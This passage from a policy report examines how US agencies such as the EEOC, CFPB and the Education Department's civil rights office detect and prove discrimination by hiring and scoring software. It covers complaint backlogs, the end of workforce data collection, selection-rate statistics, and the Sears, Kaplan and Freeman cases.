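An EEOC commissioner can sign a charge without a complainant but must first suspect discrimination, and commissioners have few ways to learn that an employer's software may be discriminating. A published New York audit would be an excellent source. A commissioner who read that an employer's tool had an impact ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants could sign a charge the same day, which gives employers another reason not to publish their audits.

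Agencies and civil rights groups can also gather evidence by using testers. In housing, where the method has the longest history, two people of different races with matching incomes and references ask about the same apartment, and the organizers compare what the landlord tells them. The Supreme Court held in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) that a tester who receives false information about whether housing is available can sue under the Fair Housing Act, even if the tester never intended to rent. The applicant in the iTutorGroup case ran the same kind of test with her own applications.

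Software makes testing less work because nobody has to visit a landlord, and a single investigator could send out hundreds of applications in a week. Even a small office could send those 300 applications from each group. But software also creates new obstacles. An employer's system may check identities, ask for a recorded interview or flag near-identical applications. A recruiting agent that searches the web for candidates will find no trace of a newly invented applicant. Testers also see only the employer's response, so they could learn that the fictional older tutors did worse without learning why.

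### Mortgage data and bank examinations

Lending has the best public data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most mortgage lenders to report what happened to each application, now along with the applicant's race, sex and income. Because the reports include people the lender refused, anyone can compare approval rates across groups. The public version omits credit scores, so a gap in approvals doesn't prove discrimination. Regulators see a fuller version and can use it to decide which lenders to examine.

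Credit cards have no equivalent. Federal rules generally bar card issuers from asking about an applicant's race, so only examiners with access to the companies could have found the disparities that the CFPB described in January 2025. Of the methods here, supervision comes closest to solving the problem of the model with no cutoff, because it doesn't require a published audit or invented applicants.

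Finding unlawful AI decisions through examinations depends on the agency's willingness to look. In April 2025, the CFPB's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, told staff in a memo to halve the number of examinations and not to pursue lending bias on statistical evidence alone. Examiners may still study scoring models for other reasons, but under that policy the disparities they reported three months earlier would not be enough to act on. The bureau's planned staff cuts would also leave few examiners to find more.

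### The end of workforce data

Since 1966, the EEOC has collected workforce data that can give it early warning of possible discrimination. Employers with 100 or more workers file a yearly report, the EEO-1, that counts their employees by sex, race and ethnicity in each job category. Investigators use the reports to compare an employer with its competitors and to spot patterns early in an investigation. If women make up 2% of a trucking company's drivers but 12% of drivers at similar companies in the same city, an investigator has a reason to ask how the company hires.

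In summer 2026 the commission voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the collection. Thousands of people commented. Becker's *Does Your Employer Discriminate?* reported in September that the agency could finalize the rule with few changes by the end of that month.

The proposal follows a recommendation in Project 2025, the policy plan that the Heritage Foundation published before the 2024 election. Project 2025 objected that the data could support disparate-impact charges and so push employers toward racial quotas, and that the categories were too crude to describe the American workforce. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, took a similar view of group outcomes in the agency's 2027 budget request, writing that efforts to promote "equity" bend civil rights law in favor of certain groups.

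The worry about quotas is partly justified, since an employer that knows the government is comparing its numbers may hire to improve them. But a low count in an EEO-1 report has never been proof of discrimination. Investigators use it as a starting point, and the data helped the agency build some of its largest settlements. Chai Feldblum, a former Democratic commissioner, told Becker that ending the collection would leave a "chasm" of several years in the data even if a later administration restarted it. She also expects that employers would want the collection back because they find the data useful.

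Losing EEO-1 reports makes unlawful hiring software harder to detect, but by less than the objections imply. The reports count an employer's workers but not the applicants it rejected, so they can't reveal a tool's pass rates. They also don't record age, so they would have shown nothing unusual about iTutorGroup. They would be most useful for comparisons over time. If several employers in one industry bought the same ranking tool and their share of Black clerks fell in the next two reports, the EEOC might notice a pattern that no single applicant could see. Employers must still keep records under the Civil Rights Act and show them to the EEOC, but an investigator has to pick an employer before asking for its records.

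The change could also affect New York City. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires bias audits to compare the categories that federal rules require employers to report on the EEO-1, and it has no list of its own. If those rules disappear, an employer could argue that no required categories remain, and the city would have to persuade a court that the old list still applies or amend the law to include one.

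## Complaint backlogs

When an agency receives more complaints in a year than it resolves, its backlog grows by the difference. Dividing the number of pending complaints by the number resolved in a year gives the number of years the agency would need, at that rate, to clear the backlog if no new complaints arrived.

State and local civil rights agencies handle some of the EEOC's charges under work-sharing agreements. The last column here is derived from the EEOC's 2027 budget request, which includes figures for those agencies' queue.

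| Fiscal year | Received | Resolved | Pending at year end | Months to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37,288 | 38,955 | 61,869 | 19 |
| 2025 | 37,208 | 40,923 | 63,974 | 19 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 35,000 | 32,795 | 66,179 | 24 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 35,000 | 34,550 | 66,629 | 23 |

Dividing the 63,974 pending charges for 2025 by that year's 40,923 resolutions gives a clearance time of 1.56 years, or about 19 months. The same calculation for 2026 gives about 24 months. Pending charges rise by only 3% between the two years, but the time to clear them rises by more than a quarter because the EEOC expects these agencies to resolve a fifth fewer charges.

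The estimates add up (63,974 plus 35,000 minus 32,795 is 66,179), but the actual figures don't. The agencies began fiscal 2025 with 61,869 pending charges and resolved 3,715 more than they received, which should have left 58,154. The published figure is 5,820 higher, and the one for 2024 is too high by 6,792. Transfers from the EEOC, reopened charges or late data entry could account for the gaps, but the EEOC doesn't explain them, so a change of a few thousand in this queue may not mean much.

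If a state agency received Elena's charge in 2026 and handled charges strictly in the order they arrived, it would reach hers in about two years. By then the insurer might have retrained its scoring tool several times, and nobody could test the version that rejected her unless the insurer had kept a copy.

### Speed and depth since the 1970s

An agency can reduce its backlog without hiring anyone by spending less time on each case. The EEOC has alternated between quick and thorough processing for half a century.

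In the 1970s, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received charges faster than its investigators could close them. Eleanor Holmes Norton, who became chair in 1977, introduced rapid processing, in which staff brought the worker and the employer together early and pressed for a settlement. The backlog fell, but critics objected that the agency was settling strong charges for too little money and missing wider patterns of discrimination. In the 1980s, under Clarence Thomas, the commission went back to investigating each charge fully, and the backlog grew again. Since 1995, the agency has sorted charges into three classes. Staff give priority to class A charges, where a violation seems likely, gather more information on class B charges, and close class C charges without a full investigation.

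Sorting charges can stop a backlog from growing. Suppose an office receives 1,000 charges a year and has 8,000 hours to investigate them. If a full investigation takes 20 hours, it completes 400, and the backlog grows by 600 a year. If it instead closes half the charges after an hour each, it has 7,500 hours left, or 15 for each of the other 500, and the backlog stops growing. But if one in 20 of the quickly closed charges was valid, 25 workers a year with good cases get no investigation, and the backlog figures don't include them.

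When money was short after 2008, the EEOC more than doubled the share of charges on its lowest-priority track, to about 30%, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *More and more workplace discrimination cases being closed before they're even investigated*. Over those years, Congress criticized the agency for its backlog but gave it little or no extra money to reduce it.

A charge about hiring software, such as Elena's, could easily end up in that class. The evidence that would move it to a higher one is in the employer's records, which staff are unlikely to request unless they have already decided that the charge deserves investigation.

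### The EEOC's fiscal 2025 figures

The EEOC received 88,201 charges in fiscal 2025 and resolved 90,743. Its inventory of pending charges fell from 52,080 to 49,807, or 4.4%, according to the EEOC's *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026). At the 2025 pace, the agency would need about six and a half months to clear those charges.

If the queue's size is steady, that figure is also roughly the average time a charge spends waiting and under review. Since an EEOC investigation takes about 10 months on average, many other charges must leave the queue much sooner. Mediation accounts for some of these, but it settled only 7,929 charges in 2025, about 9% of the total.

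HRMorning's *New EEOC Report*, an article for human resources staff, gives a higher number of new charges for 2025, 91,503, up 3.4% from 2024. That percentage is correct only if the 2024 figure is the EEOC's own 88,531, so the two sources agree on 2024 and differ on 2025. Their counts of inquiries, calls and emails differ in the same way. HRMorning probably used a different version of the 2025 data, though neither it nor the EEOC has explained the difference. The EEOC's figure of 88,201 is more believable. If the agency had received 91,503 charges and resolved 90,743, its inventory would have grown by 760, whereas with 88,201 the expected inventory is within 269 charges of the published one.

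Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, attributes the smaller inventory to better management, and in a press release the EEOC (2026) described itself as more efficient and effective while handling greater demand. It has some evidence for this. In June 2025 it replaced an appointment system that had required manual workarounds, and it began texting witnesses and possible victims instead of mailing them letters, according to the EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025). It also recovered a record $528 million for workers before going to court, 12% more than in 2024. An agency that was simply discarding charges would not usually recover more money, although a single $21 million settlement with Columbia University may account for about a third of the increase.

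The agency also credits Lucas with reversing a trend under President Biden, when the inventory grew or stayed level each year. But resolutions rose by 7.4% in 2024, Biden's last full fiscal year, and by only 4.0% in 2025. The inventory still grew in 2024 because new charges rose by 9%, and it shrank in 2025 because new charges hardly changed.

New charges might have kept rising in 2025 if more people had completed the EEOC's intake process. A person who contacts a field office first makes an inquiry, which becomes a charge only after further steps, often including an interview. Inquiries rose by 8.7% in 2025, to 269,755, while charges fell slightly. The number of charges per 100 inquiries therefore fell from about 36 in 2024 to about 33 in 2025. At the 2024 ratio, the agency would have received roughly 96,200 charges in 2025, and its inventory would have grown by more than 5,000.

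The explanation may be harmless, since people make about 93% of inquiries online and an easy-to-use website could attract more questions that the law doesn't cover. But people waiting for an interview are not part of the charge inventory, and their deadlines for filing a charge keep running. AFGE's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, a lobbying paper from the union that represents the agency's staff, describes appointment calendars as full. Some of the backlog may therefore have moved to a stage that the EEOC doesn't count.

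### Charges closed within days

The EEOC counts any closed charge as a resolution, whether the worker receives money or only a letter. In fiscal 2025, 17.5% of its resolutions favored the worker. The other 82.5% include charges that had no merit, so the low rate doesn't prove that the agency's work was careless. But the total number of resolutions doesn't show how many of these charges the agency investigated.

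Covert (2026), in *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims*, an article in The Nation, describes the case of Sebrina, a care worker in Pennsylvania. She said that a coworker had called her "colored" and that her employer suspended her after she reported it and later fired her. She contacted the EEOC on June 29, and an investigator took up her case on August 14. Five days later the agency sent her a right-to-sue letter. She had wanted an investigation but got no new information from the process.

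Three people inside the EEOC and three employment lawyers told Covert that such closures were increasingly common. The agency sources said that Lucas had pressed staff to take in far more inquiries without letting the backlog grow, while spending heavily on her own priorities. A backlog could plausibly shrink this way without staff becoming more efficient, but the evidence is one worker's story and six people's impressions, and none of them could count quick closures nationwide. The EEOC could settle the question by publishing how long each charge was open and what staff did before closing it.

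Staffing figures suggest that most investigations must be short. AFGE puts the number of investigators at about 450, after a loss of about 100 in fiscal 2025. If the agency averaged 500 over the year, each investigator closed about 166 charges on average, not counting those settled in mediation. At 1,700 working hours a year, that leaves about 10 hours per charge, some of which go to interviewing people who want to file. Ten hours may be enough for a dispute over one firing with two witnesses, but it would not be enough to obtain and test a scoring model.

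AFGE, which has an obvious interest in more hiring, says the EEOC moves charges in bulk, sometimes thousands of them, from short-staffed offices to offices with slightly more staff. The inventory figures would not show these transfers because the national total stays the same, but the investigators who receive the charges have to learn each case from the beginning.

The EEOC's internal reviewers found that 91.3% of investigations and conciliations met the agency's quality standards in 2025, down from 93.4% in 2024. The 2025 rate was the lowest in four years but still above the 89.5% target. This small decline doesn't suggest that quality has collapsed, although reviewers might approve a quick closure if the agency's own sorting rules allowed it.

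A policy decision can also shrink a backlog. The Nation (2025) reported that in September 2025 Lucas told staff to close all pending charges based on disparate impact. Any closed before the fiscal year ended on September 30 counted as resolutions for 2025. The inventory fell by only 2,273 that year, so a few thousand such closures would explain the whole decline. Those closures would also include the charges most relevant to hiring software.

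The EEOC plans to resolve charges even faster, projecting 93,468 resolutions in 2026 and 100,005 in 2027. If receipts stay flat at 88,201 a year, as it expects, the inventory would fall to about 32,700 by the end of 2027, a third below its 2025 level. A year earlier, according to AFGE, the agency had expected resolutions to drop because it was losing staff, and its inspector general warned at the end of 2025 that the losses would probably reduce output. The new target could be realistic if better software saves a great deal of time, but with 450 investigators and as many mediated settlements as in 2025, investigators would have about eight hours per charge.

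### Dismissals at the Education Department

The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights closed thousands of complaints in 2025 but still fell further behind. *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers March 11 to September 23, during most of which about half of the civil rights office's staff were on paid leave. The civil rights office received 9,269 complaints in that period and resolved 7,072, dismissing 6,353 (90%) of those. It resolved the other 719 in other ways, such as by a settlement or a finding of insufficient evidence. Those 719 averaged about 26 a week, while about 331 new complaints arrived each week.

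Axios' *Education Department tossed 3,400 civil rights complaints since mass layoff* (2025) noted that the department had promised to clear its backlog. GAO calculated that the caseload grew by about 98 cases a week between late June and late September, although officials told GAO that the office had kept up with its workload without the absent staff.

A dismissal can be proper. The office's manual lists more than 15 grounds for dismissal, including that the complainant withdrew, the problem has already been fixed or another agency is handling it. The department told a court that it was following the manual. In an earlier study of school bullying, GAO found that dismissals had already risen from 49% of resolved complaints in 2010–11 to 81% in 2019–20, partly because the department changed its guidance. A 90% rate is therefore more a warning sign than proof of wrongdoing, and outsiders can't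 check the individual decisions.

The handling of the remaining complaints is more worrying. *Justice Denied* (2026), a report from Senator Sanders's office, counted 2,705 pending cases about sexual harassment or violence, racial harassment, discriminatory discipline, and the seclusion or restraint of students. The civil rights office reached no resolution agreements in any of these categories in 2025, after reaching some in each of them in 2024. Sanders is a leading opponent of the administration, but a count of zero depends little on interpretation.

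The office may dismiss a complaint if it can't reasonably conclude that anyone broke a law it enforces, and this ground for dismissal would be especially hard on complaints about AI. Suppose a student from Vietnam complains that a detector wrongly flagged her essay as machine-written. Her complaint describes one mistake, and the office would have to investigate to learn whether the detector flags immigrants more often than other students.

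### AI-written complaints

Chatbots have made complaints much easier to write, and the CFPB now receives far more of them. It received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.66 million in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reporting, mostly the records that credit bureaus keep on borrowers.

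Hardly any of these complaints were still pending by March 2026, because the CFPB doesn't investigate most of them. It forwarded 90% to the companies concerned, nearly all within a day, and the companies usually had 15 days to answer. Software can forward six million complaints as easily as one million. The EEOC can't handle charges that way, because someone has to decide whether the employer broke the law.

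The CFPB blames part of the increase on language models and AI agents, which it says help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and baseless complaints. Its evidence is that complaints and AI use rose at the same time. But complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Growth then slowed before complaints roughly doubled in both 2024 and 2025. AI may have contributed to this later surge, but other explanations also fit. In June 2026 the CFPB listed AI tools as one of several overlapping causes, along with credit repair firms that file complaints as part of their business and social media influencers who encourage their followers to complain.

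*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) provides the best measurement of AI use in consumer complaints. It examined 687,241 complaints sent to the CFPB between January 2022 and August 2024, and estimated that language models had helped with roughly 18% of the text by late in that period. If the same share held for all complaints in 2024, about 574,000 were AI-assisted. Even if none of those people would have complained without a chatbot, their complaints would account for only a little over a third of the year's increase. Many of them probably would have complained anyway, and some may have used a chatbot to describe a real error on their credit report more clearly.

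Companies' responses do not suggest that most complaints are fake. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud, or 8% of those it had sent them. One national credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these returns. It may receive more fraudulent complaints than other companies, or it may apply the label more freely. Companies closed 40% of credit reporting complaints with nonmonetary relief, such as correcting a record. The CFPB has found that companies apply that category inconsistently, so the true share may differ.

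The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. Consumers must now take a dispute to the credit bureau first, and they must verify an email address and a phone number to create an account. American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reported that lenders and credit bureaus had asked for a change like this, complaining of "meritless" and robot-generated filings. In the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, Diane Thompson accused the agency of deliberately creating barriers at the bureaus' request. Checking identities seems reasonable when a program can submit thousands of complaints, but requiring people to go to the bureau first is harder to justify as a defense against bots, because it also delays consumers with real complaints.

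The CFPB's latest staffing proposal would cut the team that handles complaints by 40% from its size at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). The agency has also narrowed its definition of a backlog to complaints that have waited more than 30 days. If 10,000 complaints needed human review and 7,000 of them had arrived in the past 30 days, the backlog would now be 3,000. The new definition may help managers find the oldest cases, but the new backlog figures aren't comparable with earlier ones.

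The EEOC has not had a similar surge. Its inquiries rose in 2025, and chatbots may have played a part, but charges did not rise. The agency would have trouble absorbing even a modest increase in charges. If chatbots raised the number of charges by 10%, to about 97,000 a year, and resolutions stayed at their 2025 level, the inventory would grow by about 6,300 a year and double in about eight years. To keep it from growing, the same staff would have to close 7% more charges a year than in 2025.

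## Technical expertise and proof

When an agency investigates a charge about hiring software, it eventually has to persuade a judge. The evidence in a disparate-impact case is mostly statistical, and the EEOC has lost major cases because judges did not trust its statistics. The basic calculation takes minutes, but collecting the right records and answering the employer's explanation of what they show can take years.

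### Comparing selection rates

Suppose a hotel chain uses a vendor's scoring model to choose which front-desk applicants to interview. A Black applicant files a discrimination charge, and an EEOC investigator asks the chain for its records. For every applicant, she needs the information the model received, the score, the pass mark that day, the result and the applicant's race. She also needs to know which version of the model produced each score, and she will want a working copy of each version. The chain may have only the results, while the vendor holds the scores and the model. The chain and the vendor may both lack data on the race of applicants who did not report it.

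The investigator should count the applicants who passed the model's screening, not the ones who got jobs, because Title VII generally requires anyone alleging disparate impact to identify the particular practice that caused it. If the model passed white and nonwhite applicants at the same rate and the managers who interviewed them then favored white applicants, the case would concern the managers' decisions.

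If a model selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 220 of 1,000 Black applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 22%, and their ratio is 0.73. That is below the four-fifths benchmark of 0.8, which comes from guidelines that the government has since withdrawn.

The ratio doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance. To test that, a statistician first assumes that both groups have the same underlying selection rate, the overall 26%. Two samples of 1,000 people would still differ a little by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference, which here is the square root of 0.26 × 0.74 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.0196. The actual gap of 0.08 is 4.1 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, about once in 22,000 tries. Courts often call standard errors "standard deviations" and usually look for a gap of more than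 two or three.

The number of applicants makes a great difference, as these invented results show.

| Applicants in each group | Selected | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 22 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 300 and 220 | 0.73 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 and 29,100 | 0.97 | 4.4 |

With 100 applicants in each group, the ratio is as low as the hotel chain's, but chance could easily explain it. With 100,000, the gap is almost certainly real, but it is less than one percentage point, and an employer could fairly ask whether it matters. An investigator therefore needs the ratio to judge the size of a gap and the test to judge whether chance could explain it.

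### What the gap does not prove

A gap of 4.1 standard errors makes luck an implausible explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone at the hotel chain or the vendor meant to discriminate. It also doesn't show why the model preferred white applicants. Those applicants may have had more hotel experience on average, or the model may have marked down people from certain postal codes. If the model had selected Black applicants at the white rate, 80 more of them would have had interviews, but nobody can tell from the totals which 80 of the 780 it rejected.

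The gap also doesn't make the model unlawful, because the chain can defend it with a validation study, which is evidence that the scores predict job performance. The study might show that clerks who scored above 80 later got better guest reviews than clerks who scored between 60 and 80.

An expert could find several weaknesses in that study. It included only people who had passed the model's screening, so it reveals little about those who failed. Guests may have rated Black clerks lower for the same service. If the vendor trained the model on managers' past hires, a high accuracy rate may mean only that the model copies those managers' choices. Findings about the 2024 version may also not apply to the version that rejected the applicant in 2026.

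Even if the validation is sound, the agency can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused. Suppose an analyst retrains the model without postal codes, and the new version selects 275 white and 245 Black applicants while predicting guest reviews almost as accurately. The ratio rises to 0.89. Testing for such alternatives requires the training data, the vendor's learning method and someone who can rebuild the model. The CFPB's examiners did similar work on credit card lenders' models. The analyst can't simply lower the pass mark for Black applicants, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoffs by race.

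### Models that change every month

Now suppose the vendor updates the model every month and the 2,000 applications arrive evenly over a year. Each version scores about 83 applicants from each group. A gap of the same size is then only about 1.2 standard errors, so none of the 12 versions would look biased on its own.

The investigator could add the months together, but the chain could object that it had used 12 different practices. That objection would be reasonable if the two groups applied at different times. For example, the model might have selected 40% of each group before a June update and 10% of each group after it. If two-thirds of the white applicants but only two-fifths of the Black applicants applied before the update, the year's totals would still be 300 and 220, although neither version treated the groups differently.

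A statistician can avoid this mistake by comparing the groups within each version and then combining the comparisons. If the same gap appears in every month, the combined result is again about four standard errors. But this works only if someone recorded which version scored which applicant. If the vendor has deleted an old version, the agency can still calculate selection rates from the outcomes, but it can't run altered applications through that version to see what changes the score, or compare an alternative with it.

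Customization causes a similar problem. Suppose a vendor tunes its model separately for 20 small employers, and each employer has 100 white and 100 Black applicants and selects 30 of the white applicants and 22 of the Black applicants. The gap at any one employer is 1.3 standard errors. Across all 20 it is nearly six, which is strong evidence that something in the vendor's method disadvantages Black applicants. Yet a Title VII case usually targets one employer, and each of the 20 could argue that nobody had proved anything about its own version. If the agency instead tests hundreds of versions one at a time, it will wrongly accuse some employers, because about 5% of unbiased versions will look biased by chance at the usual threshold.

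### The Sears case

The EEOC had trouble with divided data long before employers used machine learning. In August 1973 a commissioner signed a charge against Sears, then the largest retailer in the United States. The agency sued in 1979, and the trial took 135 days in 1984 and 1985. Sears won on every claim in 1986 and again on appeal in 1988, more than 14 years after the charge, as Judge Wood recounted in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears, Roebuck & Company* (1988).

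The EEOC alleged that Sears had kept women out of commission sales jobs, which usually involved selling expensive goods such as furnaces and major appliances. It brought the case as disparate treatment, not disparate impact, but an employer defending a hiring model could make most of the objections Sears made to the EEOC's statistics.

The agency's statistician, Bernard Siskin, used the applications of 33,000 people whom Sears had rejected. He counted each person as an applicant for every commission job unless they had asked only for "nonsales" work. On that basis, women should have received 61.1% of the full-time commission jobs, and the shortfall was far too large to be due to chance. But the application form didn't distinguish commission work from ordinary sales work, so it could not show how many of these women wanted to sell on commission.

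Siskin then adjusted for six characteristics, including age, education and experience with the products. The expected share of women fell to 49.5% by one method and eventually to 37.2% by another. The remaining gap was below three standard deviations in some years and sales territories, and the EEOC conceded that those gaps were not statistically significant. Other gaps were still well above three standard deviations.

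The trial judge gave the analysis little weight. Siskin had chosen the six characteristics without expertise in retail or direct knowledge of Sears, and he had not adjusted for applicants' interest in commission work. He had also left out qualities that managers judged in interviews, such as assertiveness. Sears did not have to produce a better statistical model. It relied heavily on managers who testified that they had tried to recruit women for these jobs and that few were interested. The appeals court accepted the finding that women were less interested and less qualified on average. Judge Richard Cudahy dissented in part and thought the court had relied on stereotypes about women.

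Cudahy's objection has merit, since women may show little interest in jobs they believe a company will not give them. Wood recognized that problem but noted that the EEOC could have called as witnesses women who had wanted commission jobs and been turned away. It called none, although the case covered some 47,000 hires and promotions. The EEOC argued that a rejected applicant would not know whether Sears had discriminated against her. Wood thought this might be true of hiring but not of promotions and pay.

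Few applicants rejected by software will come forward as witnesses, but an agency could find some in the employer's records. In the hotel case, the investigator could look for experienced Black applicants who scored just below the pass mark and ask them about their work history and why they wanted the job. A few such witnesses would make it harder for the chain to argue that the rejected applicants were unqualified or uninterested.

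### The excluded expert in Kaplan and Freeman

In two later cases, the EEOC's statistics never reached a trial. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge must exclude expert testimony that isn't based on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other experts have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. The side offering the expert must show that the testimony is reliable.

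Both cases concerned background checks, which resemble hiring software in that an outside vendor compares every applicant with the same criteria. Kaplan, a for-profit education company, ran credit checks on applicants for certain jobs, including jobs with access to students' financial information. It introduced the checks after finding that some financial-aid officers had stolen students' money. The EEOC alleged that the checks screened out more Black applicants than white ones.

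The vendor's records covered 4,670 applicants but did not include race. The EEOC subpoenaed motor vehicle departments, and 11 states supplied records that identified applicants' race. Another 36 states and the District of Columbia supplied driver's license photographs of about 900 people. The agency's expert, the industrial psychologist Kevin Murphy, had five people classify the race of the person in each photograph. If four of them agreed, he used their answer. They did not reach that level of agreement on 11.7% of the photographs.

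In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kaplan Higher Education Corporation*, Judge Kethledge (2014) upheld the decision to exclude Murphy's work and called it a "homemade methodology". None of the raters had experience in identifying race from photographs, and Murphy had given them the applicants' names, which could have influenced their ratings. He had compared the ratings with other records for only 57 people, which he admitted was too few to show that the method was reliable. The EEOC itself discouraged employers from identifying workers' race by sight.

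The court also found that the sample was unrepresentative. Of the 1,090 applicants in Murphy's sample, 23.8% had failed the credit check, compared with 13.3% of all 4,670 and only about 10% of those he left out. This flaw was probably more serious than the raters' mistakes. If those mistakes had nothing to do with applicants' credit histories, they would usually have made a real gap look smaller. But an unrepresentative sample could have exaggerated the gap or hidden it, and the court had no way to tell which.

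In the other case, the EEOC had much better data and used it badly. Freeman, a company that runs conventions and corporate events, checked applicants' criminal records and, for some jobs, their credit. The EEOC alleged that the criminal checks had a disparate impact on Black and male applicants, and the credit checks on Black applicants. Murphy was again the main expert.

Judge Gregory (2015) wrote in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Freeman* that the trial court had found a "mind-boggling" number of errors in Murphy's database. The court looked at 41 people for whom the EEOC wanted back pay, and 29 of their records contained at least one error or omission. Seven people were missing, and nine appeared twice. Others were listed with the wrong sex, race or result. The EEOC blamed Freeman's data, but the court compared the database with what Freeman had handed over and concluded that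 Murphy had introduced the errors himself. His later reports kept some of the errors and added new ones.

Murphy also left out most of the later applicants. Freeman ran more than 1,800 checks between mid-October 2008 and August 2011, but Murphy's database included only 19 people from that period, all of whom had failed. In the rest of the data, 3.5% of applicants failed the criminal check and 9.9% failed the credit check. At a failure rate of 3.5%, a database of 2,000 checks contains only about 70 failures, so a few dozen wrong entries could change the result.

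The EEOC conceded on appeal that this was not an "A+ report" but argued that a jury should decide how much the errors mattered. Judge Steven Agee, who agreed with Gregory but wrote separately, replied that no court had accepted that argument. He was also troubled that the agency kept defending Murphy after other courts had rejected his work. The trial court in the Kaplan case had excluded him in January 2013, but the EEOC was still offering new reports from him in the Freeman case that June.

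Neither appeals court ruled that the background checks were lawful. Gregory's opinion expressly took no view on the merits. So an employer with a biased screening tool can win because the agency's expert did poor work, and the applicants then never learn whether the tool discriminated against them.

The two failures would need different remedies. In the Kaplan case, there was no usable information about race, and a hiring tool that doesn't collect it creates the same problem. In the Freeman case, the information existed, but somebody had to read the company's forms and enter the data correctly.

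### Technologists inside the agencies

In-house experts could prevent some of these mistakes. The Expert Analysis Division in the EEOC's legal office supplies expert witnesses and consultants, helps hire outside experts and builds data tools for investigators. It works on investigations as well as lawsuits, so it can tell an investigator what to request before the vendor deletes it. In April 2025 the legal office also created a division to preserve, collect and process electronic evidence. The agency's lawyers would need both divisions in a case like the hotel chain's.

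The FTC founded its Office of Technology in 2023 to give its lawyers in-house technical advice. The office has survived the change of administration, and in April 2026 the FTC still listed it among the offices that support its main bureaus, but the listing doesn't show how many engineers it has. The hiring plans Ferguson described to MLex favor lawyers and antitrust economists, and the seven statisticians the FTC was recruiting in early 2026 could work on either mergers or AI cases.

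The CFPB dismissed technologists in 2025 during wider cuts, and it now has trouble managing its own data. *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* (Bracken, 2026) describes an inspector general's report from October 2026 that rated the bureau's information security at level 2 of 5. The bureau had left its data inventory to one person, which limited how well it could track what it held. The inspector general attributed some of the weaknesses to staff losses.

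The bureau's chief information officer replied that the report lacked context. He said that the CFPB had no major security incidents in fiscal 2026 and had reduced its vulnerabilities by 55%. His defense of the bureau's security is reasonable, but the staffing problem remains. The CFPB's databases include confidential records from its examinations of financial companies. A lender whose scoring model is a trade secret has more reason to resist handing it over if the bureau can't keep track of its own data.

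Low pay makes it harder for agencies to replace the people they lose. The EEOC's 2026 budget provides an average of about $127,000 in pay per full-time equivalent, before benefits. Statisticians and lawyers probably earn more, but the ordinary federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000. Leading AI companies pay experienced engineers several times as much, often partly in shares.

The EEOC doesn't need an AI researcher to compare selection rates in a hiring case. Many statisticians and labor economists could do it well, and the agency competes for them mainly with universities and the consulting firms that testify for employers. The pay gap with AI companies matters more when the agency has to rebuild a vendor's model to look for a less discriminatory alternative, because the people who can do that could also work for the vendor.

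### Money for expert witnesses

An agency without enough experts of its own can hire them from outside. The EEOC pays for outside experts from its litigation support funding, which probably also covers costs such as deposition transcripts. That funding fell 42%, from $3.48 million in 2024 to $2.01 million in 2025, the lowest amount in the five years listed in the EEOC's annual litigation report. The report also mentions an increase, which may be left over from the previous year's edition, since funding did rise between 2023 and 2024.

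The EEOC's budget documents support the lower figure, although they use a different measure, the money the agency committed to spend during the year. By that measure, litigation support was $1.73 million in 2025. The EEOC budgeted $2.5 million for 2026 and requested the same amount for 2027. Even if it spends the full amount each year, it will have less for experts than it allocated in 2024, with no increase for inflation.

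At the end of fiscal 2025, the EEOC had 180 merits suits in progress, meaning suits over substantive violations rather than just unanswered subpoenas. The $2.01 million comes to about $11,000 per suit. If an expert charges $500 an hour, that pays for 22 hours, which might be enough to review the other side's report but not to build a database of applicants and defend it in court. Including the 120 merits suits the EEOC resolved during the year lowers the figure to $6,700 per suit.

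These averages make the shortage look worse than it is, because many of the suits concern one worker and don't need a statistician. Only 37 of the 180 were systemic cases, which challenge a policy or pattern that affects many people. If the agency had spent all $2.01 million on those, each would have received about $54,000, or 109 hours at the same rate. A case about a hiring model could use up that time before anyone looked for an alternative to the model. An employer facing claims from thousands of applicants has good reason to spend much more on its defense.

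Judges don't necessarily see the EEOC as the weaker side. In the Freeman case, Judge Agee wrote of the "vast disparity of resources" between the government and private litigants, and argued that the agency should therefore take more care. He was right that an investigation can burden a small company far more than it does the EEOC. The comparison applies less well when the employer is a national chain and its software vendor also hires experts.

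More money would not have fixed the Freeman case. The EEOC already had a list of the 41 people for whom it was seeking back pay and the company's records on them. A paralegal could have checked those names against Murphy's database in a few days and found that seven were missing.

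## Legal authority and political control

With a clean database and a good expert, the EEOC could probably prove that the hotel chain's model has a disparate impact, but since September 2025 its policy has been not to pursue disparate-impact claims. Capacity is what an agency could do with its staff, money and skills. To bring a case, it also needs a law that covers the conduct and leaders who want to enforce that law. A lack of any of these looks the same from outside, because the charge closes and the worker gets a letter. But more investigators won't help if the agency has no legal claim to bring, or if its leaders have told staff to drop the claim.

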